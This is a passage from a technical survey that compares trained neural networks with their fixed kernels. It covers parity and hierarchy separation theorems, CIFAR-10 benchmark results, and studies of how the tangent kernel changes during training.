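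Gradient descent avoids the problem by adjusting the neuron's incoming weights. For Gaussian inputs and $b^*=0$, the average of $y\,x$ is $w^*/2$, so the direction of $w^*$ can be estimated directly from the data. A trained neuron can turn towards that direction, while a random feature keeps its initial direction. Even for a linear target, the best combination of $r$ random directions captures only a fraction $r/d$ of the target on average, while a trained linear neuron can match it exactly. Yehudai and Shamir cite proofs that gradient methods learn a single ReLU neuron from Gaussian inputs. Most of those proofs leave out the bias, which Yehudai and Shamir didn't expect to be a real obstacle. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir analysed the case with a bias in 2021.

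### Parities with an easier input distribution

Changing the input distribution can make parities learnable by gradient descent while leaving them hard for kernels. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, use a parity of an odd number $k$ of coordinates. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the $k$ relevant coordinates are either all positive or all negative, and the remaining coordinates are uniform. The label is the parity in both halves.

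When the relevant coordinates are equal, each of them matches the label, because $k$ is odd. Over the whole distribution, each relevant coordinate therefore has a correlation of $\tfrac12$ with the label, and the others have none. But the uniform half is as hard for a fixed set of features as before. For $N$ features with values between $-1$ and 1, a weight vector of length at most $B$ and $k\le n/16$, Daniely and Malach prove that some set of $k$ coordinates gives a hinge loss of at least

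$$\frac12-\frac{\sqrt N\,B}{\sqrt2\cdot2^k}.$$

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units whose output is capped at 6. Gradient descent uses the exact expected hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, and the proof analyzes training in two stages.

1. The first step is large. Its step size and penalty are such that the penalty exactly cancels the hidden neurons' initial incoming weights, leaving only the gradient. For a sufficient share of the neurons, the new weights are nearly equal on the relevant coordinates and nearly zero elsewhere. These neurons depend almost entirely on the sum of the relevant coordinates.
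2. All later steps are small. The hidden layer hardly moves, and the output layer learns the parity from the new features.

The parity is a simple function of this sum. For $k=3$, the sum can be $-3$, $-1$, 1 or 3, and the corresponding parities are $-1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. A few ReLU neurons can produce these alternating values. The analysis of the second stage uses the same reasoning as Daniely's 2017 theorem, so the network behaves like a kernel method whose features were learned in a single step.

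The separation is exponential in $k$, but the theorem requires inputs with very many coordinates. For $q$ pairs of hidden neurons, the error bound includes the terms $k^8/\sqrt q$ and $qk/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, both terms are small only if the number of input coordinates $n$ is much larger than $k^{34}$, which is about $1.7\times10^{16}$ for $k=3$.

Daniely and Malach also ran a more realistic test, in which models had to tell whether the sum of a strip of handwritten digits was odd or even. They compared a trained ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons with three linear methods: the same network restricted to its tangent kernel, 512 random ReLU features, and 512 random features for a Gaussian kernel. With one digit, all the methods performed similarly. With three digits, the trained network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the linear methods barely beat guessing. The random-feature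 models might improve with more than 512 features, so this gap doesn't establish a limit on kernels in general.

### When kernels have no advantage over guessing

In Daniely and Malach's example, a kernel method can still do better than guessing, because a single relevant coordinate predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that this advantage over guessing is unavoidable if the network's output starts at zero.

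The first gradient then depends on the labels only through the vector $g=\mathbb E\,y\nabla f(x)$. If $g$ is too small to distinguish from noise, gradient descent has no useful direction to move in. If $g$ is large enough, the function $\langle g,\nabla f(x)\rangle$ belongs to the space of the tangent kernel, and its correlation with the label is $\|g\|^2$. So if gradient descent succeeds, the tangent kernel does at least slightly better than guessing, though its advantage can be tiny even when gradient descent reaches very high accuracy.

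When the initial output isn't zero, the gradient of the squared loss also includes the term $\mathbb E\,f(x)\nabla f(x)$, which depends on the inputs but not on the labels. Gradient descent can use this term to learn about the input distribution. Malach and colleagues construct a family of parities in which a small fraction of the inputs follows a different distribution that reveals the relevant coordinates. Gradient descent on a suitable model learns these parities, but no kernel with polynomially many features can reduce the squared loss below $\tfrac12-2^{-\Omega(n)}$, where $\tfrac12$ is the loss for always predicting zero. The same bound holds for any kernel, even one with infinitely many features, if the norm of the predictor is polynomial. Choosing the kernel at random doesn't help either.

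In one extreme example, a model with just two parameters reaches any desired loss after one sufficiently accurate gradient step, while the same model's tangent kernel at initialisation does no better than predicting zero. The models in these examples are differentiable functions built for the purpose, so the results show what gradient descent can do in principle but are weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

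### Learning a simple part first

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, get their advantage from the structure of the target instead of the input distribution. Their targets have the form

$$H(x)=F(x)+\alpha\,G(F(x)),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are smooth two-layer networks and $\alpha$ is small. The learner is a residual network with three layers of weights. Its first hidden layer produces an estimate of the target, and its second hidden layer adds a correction computed from that estimate. Stochastic gradient descent trains both hidden layers together on the squared loss, while the output weights keep their random values.

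For any input distribution, the number of examples the network needs depends on how complicated $F$ and $G$ are separately. For a kernel method, it depends on how complicated the composed function $G(F(x))$ is, which can be much more complicated than either part. In the proof's example, at least some of the $d$ coordinates are uniform and independent, and $F$ selects $k$ of these and scales them to $\pm1$. Each of the target function's $k$ outputs is one of the selected coordinates plus $\alpha$ times the product of all of them. For $k=3$, one output might be $x_5+\alpha\,x_5x_{17}x_{60}$.

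The network easily learns the single coordinates, which identify the inputs that matter. Its second hidden layer then only has to learn a product of $k$ numbers. A kernel method can also learn the single coordinates, but it cannot use them to find the product. By the counting argument, it needs on the order of $d^k$ examples if the number of uniform coordinates is proportional to $d$. With fewer examples, its squared error stays above $\alpha^2$, while the network reduces its error to about $\alpha^4$.

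The network needs about $d/\alpha^8$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $k$. With $\alpha=d^{-0.1}$, this is $d^{1.8}$. For $\alpha=0.1$, the factor $1/\alpha^8$ is 100 million, so the advantage appears only for large $d$ or $k$. Daniely and Malach point out that the advantage is only polynomial for fixed $k$, because a kernel method can learn the product with enough data.

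In the proof, the weights of each hidden layer stay close to their random initial values, as in the kernel regime. But the second layer receives an input that the first layer has learned, so the network isn't equivalent to a fixed kernel. Training the layers one after the other might not work, because the first layer's error of order $\alpha$ could prevent the second from learning the correction. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a follow-up extends their approach to deeper networks and removes the $\alpha^4$ limit on accuracy. In the follow-up, training the upper layers helps correct errors in the lower ones.

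### A chain of kernels

Daniely's *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (January 2026) proved that a similar approach works for hierarchies of any polynomial depth. Each example has $n$ labels, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the labels form a hierarchy that the algorithm doesn't know. Labels at the lowest level are simple functions of the input, and those at each higher level are simple functions of labels from lower levels. "Simple" means the sign of a polynomial of some constant degree $K$, with moderate coefficients and values at least 1 away from zero.

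The learner is a residual network. After the first layer, which has no skip connection, each layer computes

$$z\ \mapsto\ z+W_2\,\sigma(W_1z+b),$$

where $z$ is the output of the layer below. $W_1$ and $b$ are random and never change. $W_2$ starts at zero, and gradient descent trains it one layer at a time. Until its turn comes, a layer just passes on its input, and a fixed orthogonal matrix turns the last layer's output into predictions.

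Training one layer is therefore the same convex problem as fitting a linear predictor on random features. If the layer's input has coordinates $\pm1$, the kernel of those features is the conjugate kernel of a single layer with biases, where the biases now have variance $\beta^2$. The biases supply any missing lower powers, so for any bounded, non-constant activation, the kernel space contains all polynomials of degree up to $K$.

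In higher layers, the inputs are vectors of earlier predictions, which can be anywhere between $-1$ and 1, so the vectors' lengths vary. Daniely sets $\beta$ close to 1, so that most of each neuron's pre-activation comes from its bias and the pre-activation's variance is always close to 1. This raises the polynomials' norms, but only by a factor of $(1-\beta^2)^{-K/2}$. With enough neurons, the layer's random features can then approximate every polynomial the next level needs.

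After a layer has learned a label, its prediction may have the right sign but a small value, such as 0.1 instead of 1. The next level is a simple function of the true labels but may not be a simple function of these weak predictions. Additional layers solve this by moving the predictions towards $-1$ or 1. The proof uses the polynomial $1.5z-0.5z^3$, which each layer can approximate. Applying it repeatedly to 0.1 gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97.

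The chain can need far fewer examples than a single kernel when the target is a product of coordinates. Suppose the target is a product of 16 unknown coordinates out of 100. There are $1.3\times10^{18}$ such products, so with uniform inputs a fixed kernel needs on the order of that many examples. Suppose instead that each example also has labels for the 100 coordinates themselves, and for products of 2, 4 and 8 of the relevant coordinates that combine in pairs to form the target. Every product is then a product of two simpler labels, so each level needs only polynomials of degree 2, and the number of examples needed no longer depends on the target's degree in the original coordinates.

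More generally, the theorem covers any circuit of polynomial size, including those of polynomial depth, if a label is added for the output of each gate. To Daniely's knowledge, earlier theorems about gradient descent on networks only covered functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute.

The bounds are polynomial but very large. If each label depends on at most two simpler ones, the theorem requires about 4,600 layers per level with a million examples. In the example with 100 coordinates, it requires around $10^{29}$ random neurons per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding bound on the number of examples is larger than the number the fixed kernel needs, so the chain is guaranteed an advantage only for products of many more coordinates. Daniely expects the bounds to be far from optimal.

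### The price of the extra labels

The theorem requires every training example to come with all its labels. If the inputs are uniform and the only label is a product of 16 coordinates, gradient descent has almost no signal, as the counting argument showed. The labels for smaller products provide the missing signal.

Daniely argues that such supervision isn't entirely artificial, since people label images and text with concepts at many levels, from "curved line" to "car". To formalise this, he models the labeller's brain as a circuit in which each unit depends on at most $K$ units of the layer before. The labeller can't report the units directly, so each extra label is a majority vote among $k$ randomly chosen units of one layer, some with their signs reversed. Every vote is slightly correlated with each unit it includes, so averaging enough votes recovers the units. With $d$ units per layer,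 somewhat more than $k^2d\log|\mathcal X|$ votes per layer are enough to form a hierarchy that the network can learn, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs.

In real datasets, an example usually comes with only one of the labels that apply to it. A picture of a dog might have the label "dog" but not "animal". Daniely notes that some efficient algorithm can learn the hierarchy from such data, but it is an open problem whether gradient descent on a neural network can. The proof also depends on training one layer at a time and on an unusual loss, which is infinite when a prediction has the wrong sign or exceeds 1 in absolute value.

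### Hierarchies without intermediate labels

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary pairs of inputs and labels are enough for one type of hierarchy. A random hierarchy model generates an input from its label. The label is a single symbol, which one of $m$ possible rules replaces with $s$ new symbols. Each new symbol is replaced in the same way, and after $L$ rounds the input has $s^L$ symbols. Each group of $s$ symbols has only one possible parent, so the input determines the label. The learner sees the input and the label but none of the symbols in between.

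The network has $L$ convolutional layers whose windows match the groups. As in Daniely's theorem, each layer computes random features of the layer below, here Rahimi and Recht's random cosines and sines for a Gaussian kernel, and trains only a linear map on top of them. The layers learn in order, starting from the input, and each uses ridge regression to predict the final label from the first group of symbols at its level.

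One group is rarely enough to predict the label, but training the layer to predict it from one group still produces useful features. Two groups with the same parent symbol imply the same label probabilities, so the layer gives them nearly the same output. Groups with different parents usually imply different probabilities, so their outputs differ. The next layer's Gaussian kernel makes these differing outputs nearly orthogonal, which gives it a clean representation of the hidden parent symbols. Daniely's network receives intermediate labels as data, while this network infers features from the final label to use in their place.

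The probabilities implied by groups $l$ levels below the label typically differ by about $m^{-l/2}$. Probabilities estimated from $N$ examples have an error of about $1/\sqrt N$, so telling the groups apart takes about $m^l$ examples. The lowest layer needs the most examples, so the total is about $m^L$, ignoring smaller factors. With $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=5$, the input has 32 symbols and $m^L$ is 1,024.

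Cagnetta and colleagues, who introduced these models, had conjectured this figure for deep networks and estimated that shallow ones need about $m^{s^L}$ examples, or $1.8\times10^{19}$ in the same case. Ren and colleagues have proved the conjecture for deep networks, but the estimate for shallow ones is still based on heuristic arguments and experiments, so the separation between the two is not yet proved.

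Ren and colleagues' theorem requires the label to be correlated with small groups of symbols at every level, a condition that a parity with uniform inputs doesn't meet. They prove that the condition holds with high probability for suitably random rules when $m$, $s$ and the number of symbols per level grow like the logarithm of the input length. The network's designer must also know $s$ in advance, and they leave open whether a network can learn when the shape of the hierarchy is unknown.

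## Benchmarks: trained networks against their kernels

The targets in these proofs are deliberately hard for kernels, so we can't infer from them how much worse a fixed kernel performs than a trained network on ordinary data. Most experiments on this question use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. In 2017, Daniely remarked that for standard convolutional networks, the conjugate kernel's space contains functions that perform almost as well on CIFAR-10 as the function the network learns.

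In *Random Features for Compositional Kernels*, Daniely and colleagues compared ten ReLU skeletons. Nine had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, and the tenth had a single fully connected layer. For each skeleton, they trained a linear predictor on a million random features of the conjugate kernel. They also trained an ordinary network with 64 channels per convolutional layer and 384 neurons per fully connected layer. Both methods used all the training images, with whitened inputs and random crops, flips and colour changes.

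The best convolutional network reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for its kernel, which made 18% more errors. Over the nine convolutional skeletons, the results were fairly close, with the network leading by 3.3 to 5.3 percentage points. The fully connected kernel beat its network by 60.0% to 55.1%. Neither method was tested at its best, since the random features only approximate the kernel and the networks were small.

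### Exact convolutional kernels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) avoided the approximation error in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* by computing the tangent kernel of a convolutional network exactly, using an efficient algorithm that works with or without pooling. They compared these kernels with 1,024-channel networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set, without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images), batch normalisation or a penalty on the weights. The table shows the test accuracies in per cent.

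| Layers | Network, no pooling | Tangent kernel, no pooling | Network, global pooling | Tangent kernel, global pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

Arora and colleagues emphasise the gap of about 6 points between the best network and the best kernel. Without pooling, however, the gap depends strongly on depth. The kernel is 5 points ahead at four layers and 11 points behind at 21, because the network keeps improving with depth while the kernel does not. Some of the kernel's lead over shallow networks also comes from poor optimisation, since the three-layer network without pooling did not fit its training data.

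In 2020, Shankar, Fang and colleagues returned to the conjugate kernel in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*. They computed it exactly for the "Myrtle" networks, which consist only of 3×3 convolutions, 2×2 average pooling and ReLUs. They first applied ZCA whitening to the images, a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixels. With all 50,000 images and no augmentation, the ten-layer network reached 91.2% accuracy and its kernel reached 87.5%.

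Adding a mirror image of every training image raised the network's accuracy to 93.4%. The best kernel result with mirror images was 89.8%, from a variant that replaces the ReLU's dual with a Gaussian formula, so it isn't exactly the network's own kernel. About half a point of the kernel's accuracy came from two extra techniques, one of which Shankar and colleagues tuned on the test set. Also adding random crops and masked-out squares raised the network's accuracy to 96.0%. The kernel could not use as much augmentation, because the largest tables of kernel values already took about 1,000 GPU hours to compute.

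On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the five-layer network and its kernel both reached 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ten-layer network reached 64.7% without augmentation, and the Gaussian variant of its kernel reached 65.3%. Mirror images and batch normalisation raised the network to 74.7%, while the kernel with mirror images reached only 68.2%. Shankar and colleagues suspect that the network's training was unstable when it scored 64.7%, so its near tie with the kernel is weak evidence of what the architecture can do.

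### Where the gap comes from

Preprocessing explains part of the difference between these results. Without ZCA whitening, the accuracy of the five-layer Myrtle kernel fell from 85.8% to 77.7%, while the corresponding network's accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 87.8%. This widened the gap between them from 4 points to about 10.

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) changed one training choice at a time on CIFAR-10 to isolate the effect of each. They tested a fully connected network with three layers of width 2,048 and an eight-layer convolutional network with 512 channels, with and without global pooling. Their base case used the squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no regularisation, which should keep a wide network close to its tangent kernel. The kernels outperformed the fully connected network and the convolutional network without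 pooling, but did worse than the convolutional network with pooling.

Several changes then affected the comparison:

- **Averaging networks.** Averaging the predictions of several fully connected networks, each with different initial weights, closed the gap to the kernel. Their deficit was therefore mostly random variation between networks.
- **Larger learning rates.** These added 1–2 points for the fully connected network and the convolutional network with pooling. Without pooling, the gain was about 5 points under the standard scaling and almost nothing under the tangent-kernel scaling.
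- **Penalising large weights.** This added 1–2 points for every architecture. Combining it with early stopping added another 10–15 points for the convolutional network without pooling, which then beat its kernel.

Large learning rates and weight penalties can each take even a very wide network out of the kernel regime. They helped most in networks without pooling, where the conjugate kernel is the same whether or not positions share weights. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a network without pooling can benefit from weight sharing only when it is far from the kernel regime.

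Switching from the conjugate to the tangent kernel doesn't close the gap with trained networks. Although the tangent kernel describes training all the layers, the conjugate kernel usually did as well or better in these experiments. With pooling and augmentation, the conjugate kernel scored 84.8% and the tangent kernel 83.7%. The network's remaining advantage must therefore come from something that neither fixed kernel captures.

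Data augmentation was harder to assess because it increases the computation that kernels require. Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of many kernel predictors, each fitted to a separately augmented batch. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues instead spread the computation over many GPUs and trained a single predictor on a CIFAR-10 training set enlarged 20-fold, to a million images. The second row below shows the 2023 results, and the other rows come from Lee and colleagues.

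| Method, with augmentation | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, global pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate kernel, averaged over batches | 62.4 | 73.2 | 84.8 |
| Kernel, 20-fold training set | 64.1 | 81.3 | – |
| Network, small learning rate, no weight penalty | 65.3 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| Network, large learning rate, weight penalty | 69.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 |

Without pooling, the larger training set narrowed the gap between the kernel and the best network from 12.4 points to 4.3. The two studies used different augmentations, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the original gap seems to have come from the kernel's limited access to augmented data. With pooling, the kernel and the network trained with a small learning rate are almost equal. Training with a larger learning rate and a weight penalty gives the network its lead of about 2 points.

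With augmentation, the fully connected results are less favourable to kernels than in the base case, and even the network trained with a small learning rate beats both kernel methods. The kernel in Daniely and colleagues' experiment, which also used augmentation, may therefore have won partly because the network's width was only 384.

With the 20-fold training set, a tuned ten-layer Myrtle kernel reached 91.2% accuracy, which Adlam and colleagues believed to be the highest published for a kernel method. The corresponding network reached 96.0%, so the kernel made more than twice as many errors. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder test set, the kernel reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%. The gap in points is larger there, but the kernel again made about twice as many errors.

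### Does the gap widen with more data?

To study larger training sets, Adlam and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a collection of artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Except on very small training sets, the kernels' test loss fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude. It fell fastest for the convolutional kernel with pooling and slowest for the fully connected one. With 1.6 million training images, the Myrtle kernel reached 89.5% accuracy on new CIFAR-5m images, compared with 89.4% for ResNet-18, a residual network trained on the same collection. The two architectures differ, so this comparison doesn't test a network against its own kernel, but the results show that a fixed kernel can keep improving with training sets much larger than CIFAR-10.

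The same kernel reached 44.7% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. Adlam and colleagues quote 43.1% and 45.4% for two modern networks of other designs, also without augmentation. Each kernel value for full-size ImageNet images would take about 2,400 times as much computation as for CIFAR-10.

Kernels also did well on some scientific data. Using 350,000 training examples, the kernel of a graph network predicted the biological activity of molecules with an average precision of 0.265. Two comparable finite networks scored 0.202 and 0.227, while the best specialised method scored 0.301.

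*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) gives more direct evidence on the effect of data. It defines the "feature learning gap" as the test error of the tangent kernel minus that of the network, when both are trained on the same number of examples. On CIFAR-10, the kernel did about as well as a feed-forward network until about 10,000 examples. On synthetic functions that depend on only a few coordinates or directions of the input, it did clearly worse after about 1,000. These functions resemble the hard targets from the previous section, so the theory predicts an earlier and larger gap.

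The point at which the network overtakes the kernel also depends on how well the network is trained. Shankar and colleagues found that, on small random subsets of CIFAR-10, their network did much worse than both the conjugate kernel and Arora and colleagues' tangent kernel, but beat both when they added batch normalisation.

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) isolates feature learning more cleanly by comparing infinitely wide two-layer networks that differ only in how strongly they learn features. The networks were trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. Feature learning lowered the test loss for most training-set sizes, but in a narrow range of small training sets, fixed features could do better because the feature-learning network overfitted.

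A kernel's accuracy can come much closer to the network's when the kernel is computed from the trained weights. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) tests this by predicting a critical temperature for materials. Kernel regression with the trained network's tangent kernel gave errors of 2.24 and 7.61 kelvin on two measures, compared with 2.11 and 7.20 for the network itself. The tangent kernel at random initialisation did substantially worse, so most of the useful structure came from training. *Kernel Reboot* (2026), which studies networks that represent a signal as a function of position, likewise attributes the poor performance of infinite-width kernels to their fixed features.

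The gap between networks and their kernels therefore seems to widen with more data on many tasks, but no matched comparison on natural images has used millions of examples. On CIFAR-10, the best kernel and network results for the same basic architecture are still about 5 points apart. Differences in augmentation may explain some of that gap, and the rest is consistent with feature learning.

### Ranking architectures by their kernels

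A kernel that is less accurate than its network might still show which architecture is best. In 2016, Daniely and colleagues suggested that training only the last layer, which is a convex problem, could help choose among architectures before training them fully. Saxe and colleagues had already tried this idea in 2011. According to Daniely and colleagues, they used the last-layer accuracy of random networks to rank fully trained ones.

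For the ten skeletons from the 2017 experiment, the kernel ranked the best two networks and the worst three correctly, and made mistakes only among the five in between. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.92. It is still 0.88 without the fully connected skeleton, which is an easy case. However, the nine convolutional networks are within 3.5 points of each other, and two pairs differ by no more than three test images, so part of the order could be chance.

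Shankar and colleagues also report that a network's accuracy strongly predicts that of its kernel. Accuracy rises with depth both for their three Myrtle networks (89.8%, 90.2% and 91.2%) and for the corresponding kernels (85.8%, 86.6% and 87.5%). Three architectures from one family are weak evidence, though, because two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six.

Arora and colleagues proposed a version that uses the tangent kernel on only 2,000 training images, which requires kernel values for about 2 million pairs instead of 1.25 billion. Across their ten architectures, the rank correlation between the small kernel and the fully trained network is 0.79. The kernel correctly ranks pooling above no pooling at every depth, but it ranks depths much less reliably. Among the five architectures without pooling, the correlation is only 0.3, and the kernel ranks the 21-layer network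 fourth, although it is the best of the five when fully trained.

Using all the training data makes this worse. The full kernel ranks the 21-layer network last among the five, although the trained network is more than 6 points better than any of the others. So a kernel can identify a helpful architectural feature if the benefit is already present at random initialisation, as with pooling, but not if it appears only during training.

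Using a network's kernel instead of training the network doesn't always save computation. Daniely and colleagues trained on a million random features for 120 passes over the data, compared with 200 passes for the small networks. Exact convolutional kernels can take hundreds of GPU hours. A saving is most plausible with a small sample of images, or when only the last layer of an ordinary random network is trained.

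### Equal accuracy and different functions

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can learn different functions. If a network and a kernel both reach 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images, each misclassifies 1,000. They could misclassify the same images or entirely different ones, in which case they would disagree on 2,000 images.

Lee and colleagues tested networks on shifted images and found a difference that may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. As the shifts grew, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network. A narrow version trained with a weight penalty lost accuracy much more slowly, so it had learned to make better use of its convolutional structure.

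A difference in accuracy can also come from numerical error or incomplete training rather than from what the kernel space contains. For convolutional networks with pooling, Lee and colleagues found that single-precision arithmetic starts to cause errors in the kernel method at around 10,000 examples. They also trained the linear approximation of a finite network of this type around its initial weights. After more than 10 million steps, it reached only about 70% test accuracy, less than the exact infinite-width kernel. Gradient descent could not finish fitting the data because the training problem was so badly conditioned.

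If a network matches its kernel's test accuracy, that doesn't mean the kernel's sample-size guarantee also applies to the network, because test accuracy doesn't determine the norm of the function the network learned, or whether that function is in the kernel space.

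## Measurements of how training changes the kernel

Several researchers have measured the kernel itself, usually the tangent kernel, during training, because test accuracy doesn't show whether the kernel at initialisation still describes the trained network. They found large changes in networks trained from random weights with ordinary learning rates. The main cases without large changes were training with very small steps and fine-tuning pretrained models on small datasets.

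### How to compare kernels

Evaluate two kernels on the same inputs and call the resulting tables $G$ and $H$. Their alignment is

$$A(G,H)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}H_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the tables, treated as long vectors. It ignores overall scale, so it equals 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Replacing $H$ with the table of products $y_iy_j$ measures alignment with labels of $\pm1$. A high value then means inputs with the same label tend to have high similarity.

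For example, take two inputs with labels $+1$ and $-1$, whose similarity falls from 0.5 to $-0.5$ during training:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The products of matching entries in $G$ and $H$ sum to 1.5, and the squared entries of each table sum to 2.5, so their alignment is $1.5/2.5=0.6$. The label table has 1 on the diagonal and $-1$ elsewhere. Its alignment is $1/(2\sqrt{2.5})\approx0.32$ with $G$ and $3/(2\sqrt{2.5})\approx0.95$ with $H$.

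Two kernels can be highly aligned without being equally useful. Suppose a large dataset has two classes of equal size. One kernel gives every pair of different images a similarity of 0.5, so it contains no information about the classes. Another gives 0.6 within a class and 0.4 between classes, which is enough to classify every image correctly. The alignment between these kernels is about 0.98.

Researchers therefore also take the kernel from a partly or fully trained network, run a kernel method with it and measure the test error. This suggests a practical criterion for the kernel regime. The initial kernel should give nearly the same predictions as the trained network, and its error should fall at the same rate as the network's when the training set grows.

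### Early evidence for small changes

In 2016, Daniely and colleagues suggested that training may change the representation only moderately. Part of their evidence came from Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein's *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015), which studied convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Giryes and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the farthest image of the same class and to the nearest image of another class, both for the raw inputs and for the outputs of the last convolutional layer, then compared the distances. According to Daniely and colleagues, the distribution of distances barely differed between random and trained networks on these datasets, and differed moderately on ImageNet.

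Giryes and colleagues also compared a trained 19-layer ImageNet network with their theory of random weights. They estimated that a random ReLU layer shrinks angles below 45° to about 0.95 of their size on average. At that rate, angles would shrink to 0.66 of their original size after eight layers and 0.44 after sixteen, and the trained network's ratios were centred close to these values.

Training can therefore preserve the overall geometry of the data. But a histogram of distances doesn't show which pairs of images moved, and classification depends mostly on images near the boundary between classes. Giryes and colleagues concluded that the purpose of training is to deal with those images. As the example with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 shows, such a change can look small in an average over all pairs.

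### The first few epochs

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the tangent kernel of ResNet20, a small residual network, over 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs, then at a slower, steady rate. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown wasn't just a result of reducing the learning rate during training.

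They then interrupted ordinary training at various epochs, replaced the network with its linear approximation around the current weights, and trained the approximation instead, which kept the kernel fixed. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as full training.

However, the linear approximation starts from the network's current predictions, so some of its accuracy comes from the earlier training rather than from the kernel. *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) avoids this by using only the kernel. Long trained convolutional and fully connected networks with about 100,000 weights each to separate two classes, either similar handwritten digits or cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. At various epochs, he used the network's tangent kernel to train a support vector machine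 that separates all the training examples by the widest possible margin.

For fully connected networks on digits and the convolutional network on cats and dogs, the kernel became much more accurate, mostly within a few epochs. For convolutional networks on digits, the random kernel was already good and improved little. Where the kernel improved a lot, it improved before the network's own predictions did. For much of training, the support vector machine had a lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, though the network eventually caught up.

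Long also compared the tangent kernel with its last-layer part, the conjugate kernel. The two were closely aligned at initialisation and stayed so after training for convolutional networks on digits, but not for fully connected networks or for networks trained on cats and dogs. Even so, the conjugate kernel usually gave nearly the same accuracy as the tangent kernel, so most of the useful changes were in the last hidden layer.

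In the convolutional networks, training made the kernel more sensitive to an image's global structure, meaning how its parts fit together. Long swapped the upper-left and lower-right quarters of each image, which leaves most local detail intact. The similarity between the original and the scrambled image was lower under the trained kernel than under the random kernel.

### Does the kernel settle down?

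Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute that training divides into an early phase that chooses a kernel and a later phase that acts as a kernel method. The slowdown after a few epochs suggests this division, which could let kernel theory describe training after the early phase. They trained a convolutional Myrtle network on 64,000 artificial images of dogs and horses from CIFAR-5m, and tested kernels taken at different times.

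For about half an epoch, the network behaved like its initial kernel. After that, each doubling of the training time reduced the test error of the extracted kernel by about the same factor, until the network fitted 95% of the training data at 32 epochs. The error therefore fell by about the same proportion from epoch 16 to 32 as from epoch 1 to 2. The improvement per epoch shrank, which is consistent with the measurements by Fort and Long, but the kernel didn't settle early in training.

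Training the network on more data also produced a better kernel. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on up to about a million examples and fitted each kernel to 500 examples. The error kept falling as the network's training set grew. A kernel from a network trained on $n$ examples did about as well as the network itself when fitted to $n$ examples. This held even when those examples were new, so the kernel hadn't simply memorised the labels.

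The result with new examples matters for the learning guarantees because the sample-size bound requires a kernel fixed in advance. A kernel that depends on the training labels doesn't meet this condition on the same data, but it does if one trains the network on half the data and fits its kernel to the other half. In this experiment, splitting the data this way would do about as much harm as losing half of it. The bound is still only useful if the target has a small norm under the new kernel, which we can't determine from the architecture alone.

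### Width and learning rate

Vyas and colleagues also measured how quickly the test error falls with the number of training examples $n$, by fitting curves that behave like $n^{-\beta}$ before they level off. They used the same optimiser for the network and its kernels, and a scaling that would make them all agree at infinite width. The last column below converts $\beta$ into the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the error.

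| Learner | $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 64 channels, base learning rate | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Network, learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 8 times |
| Network, learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 14 times |
| Network, learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 | 30 times |
| Network, 16 channels | 0.276 | 12 times |
| Network, 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 12 times |
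| Tangent kernel, infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Tangent kernel of the 64-channel network at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |

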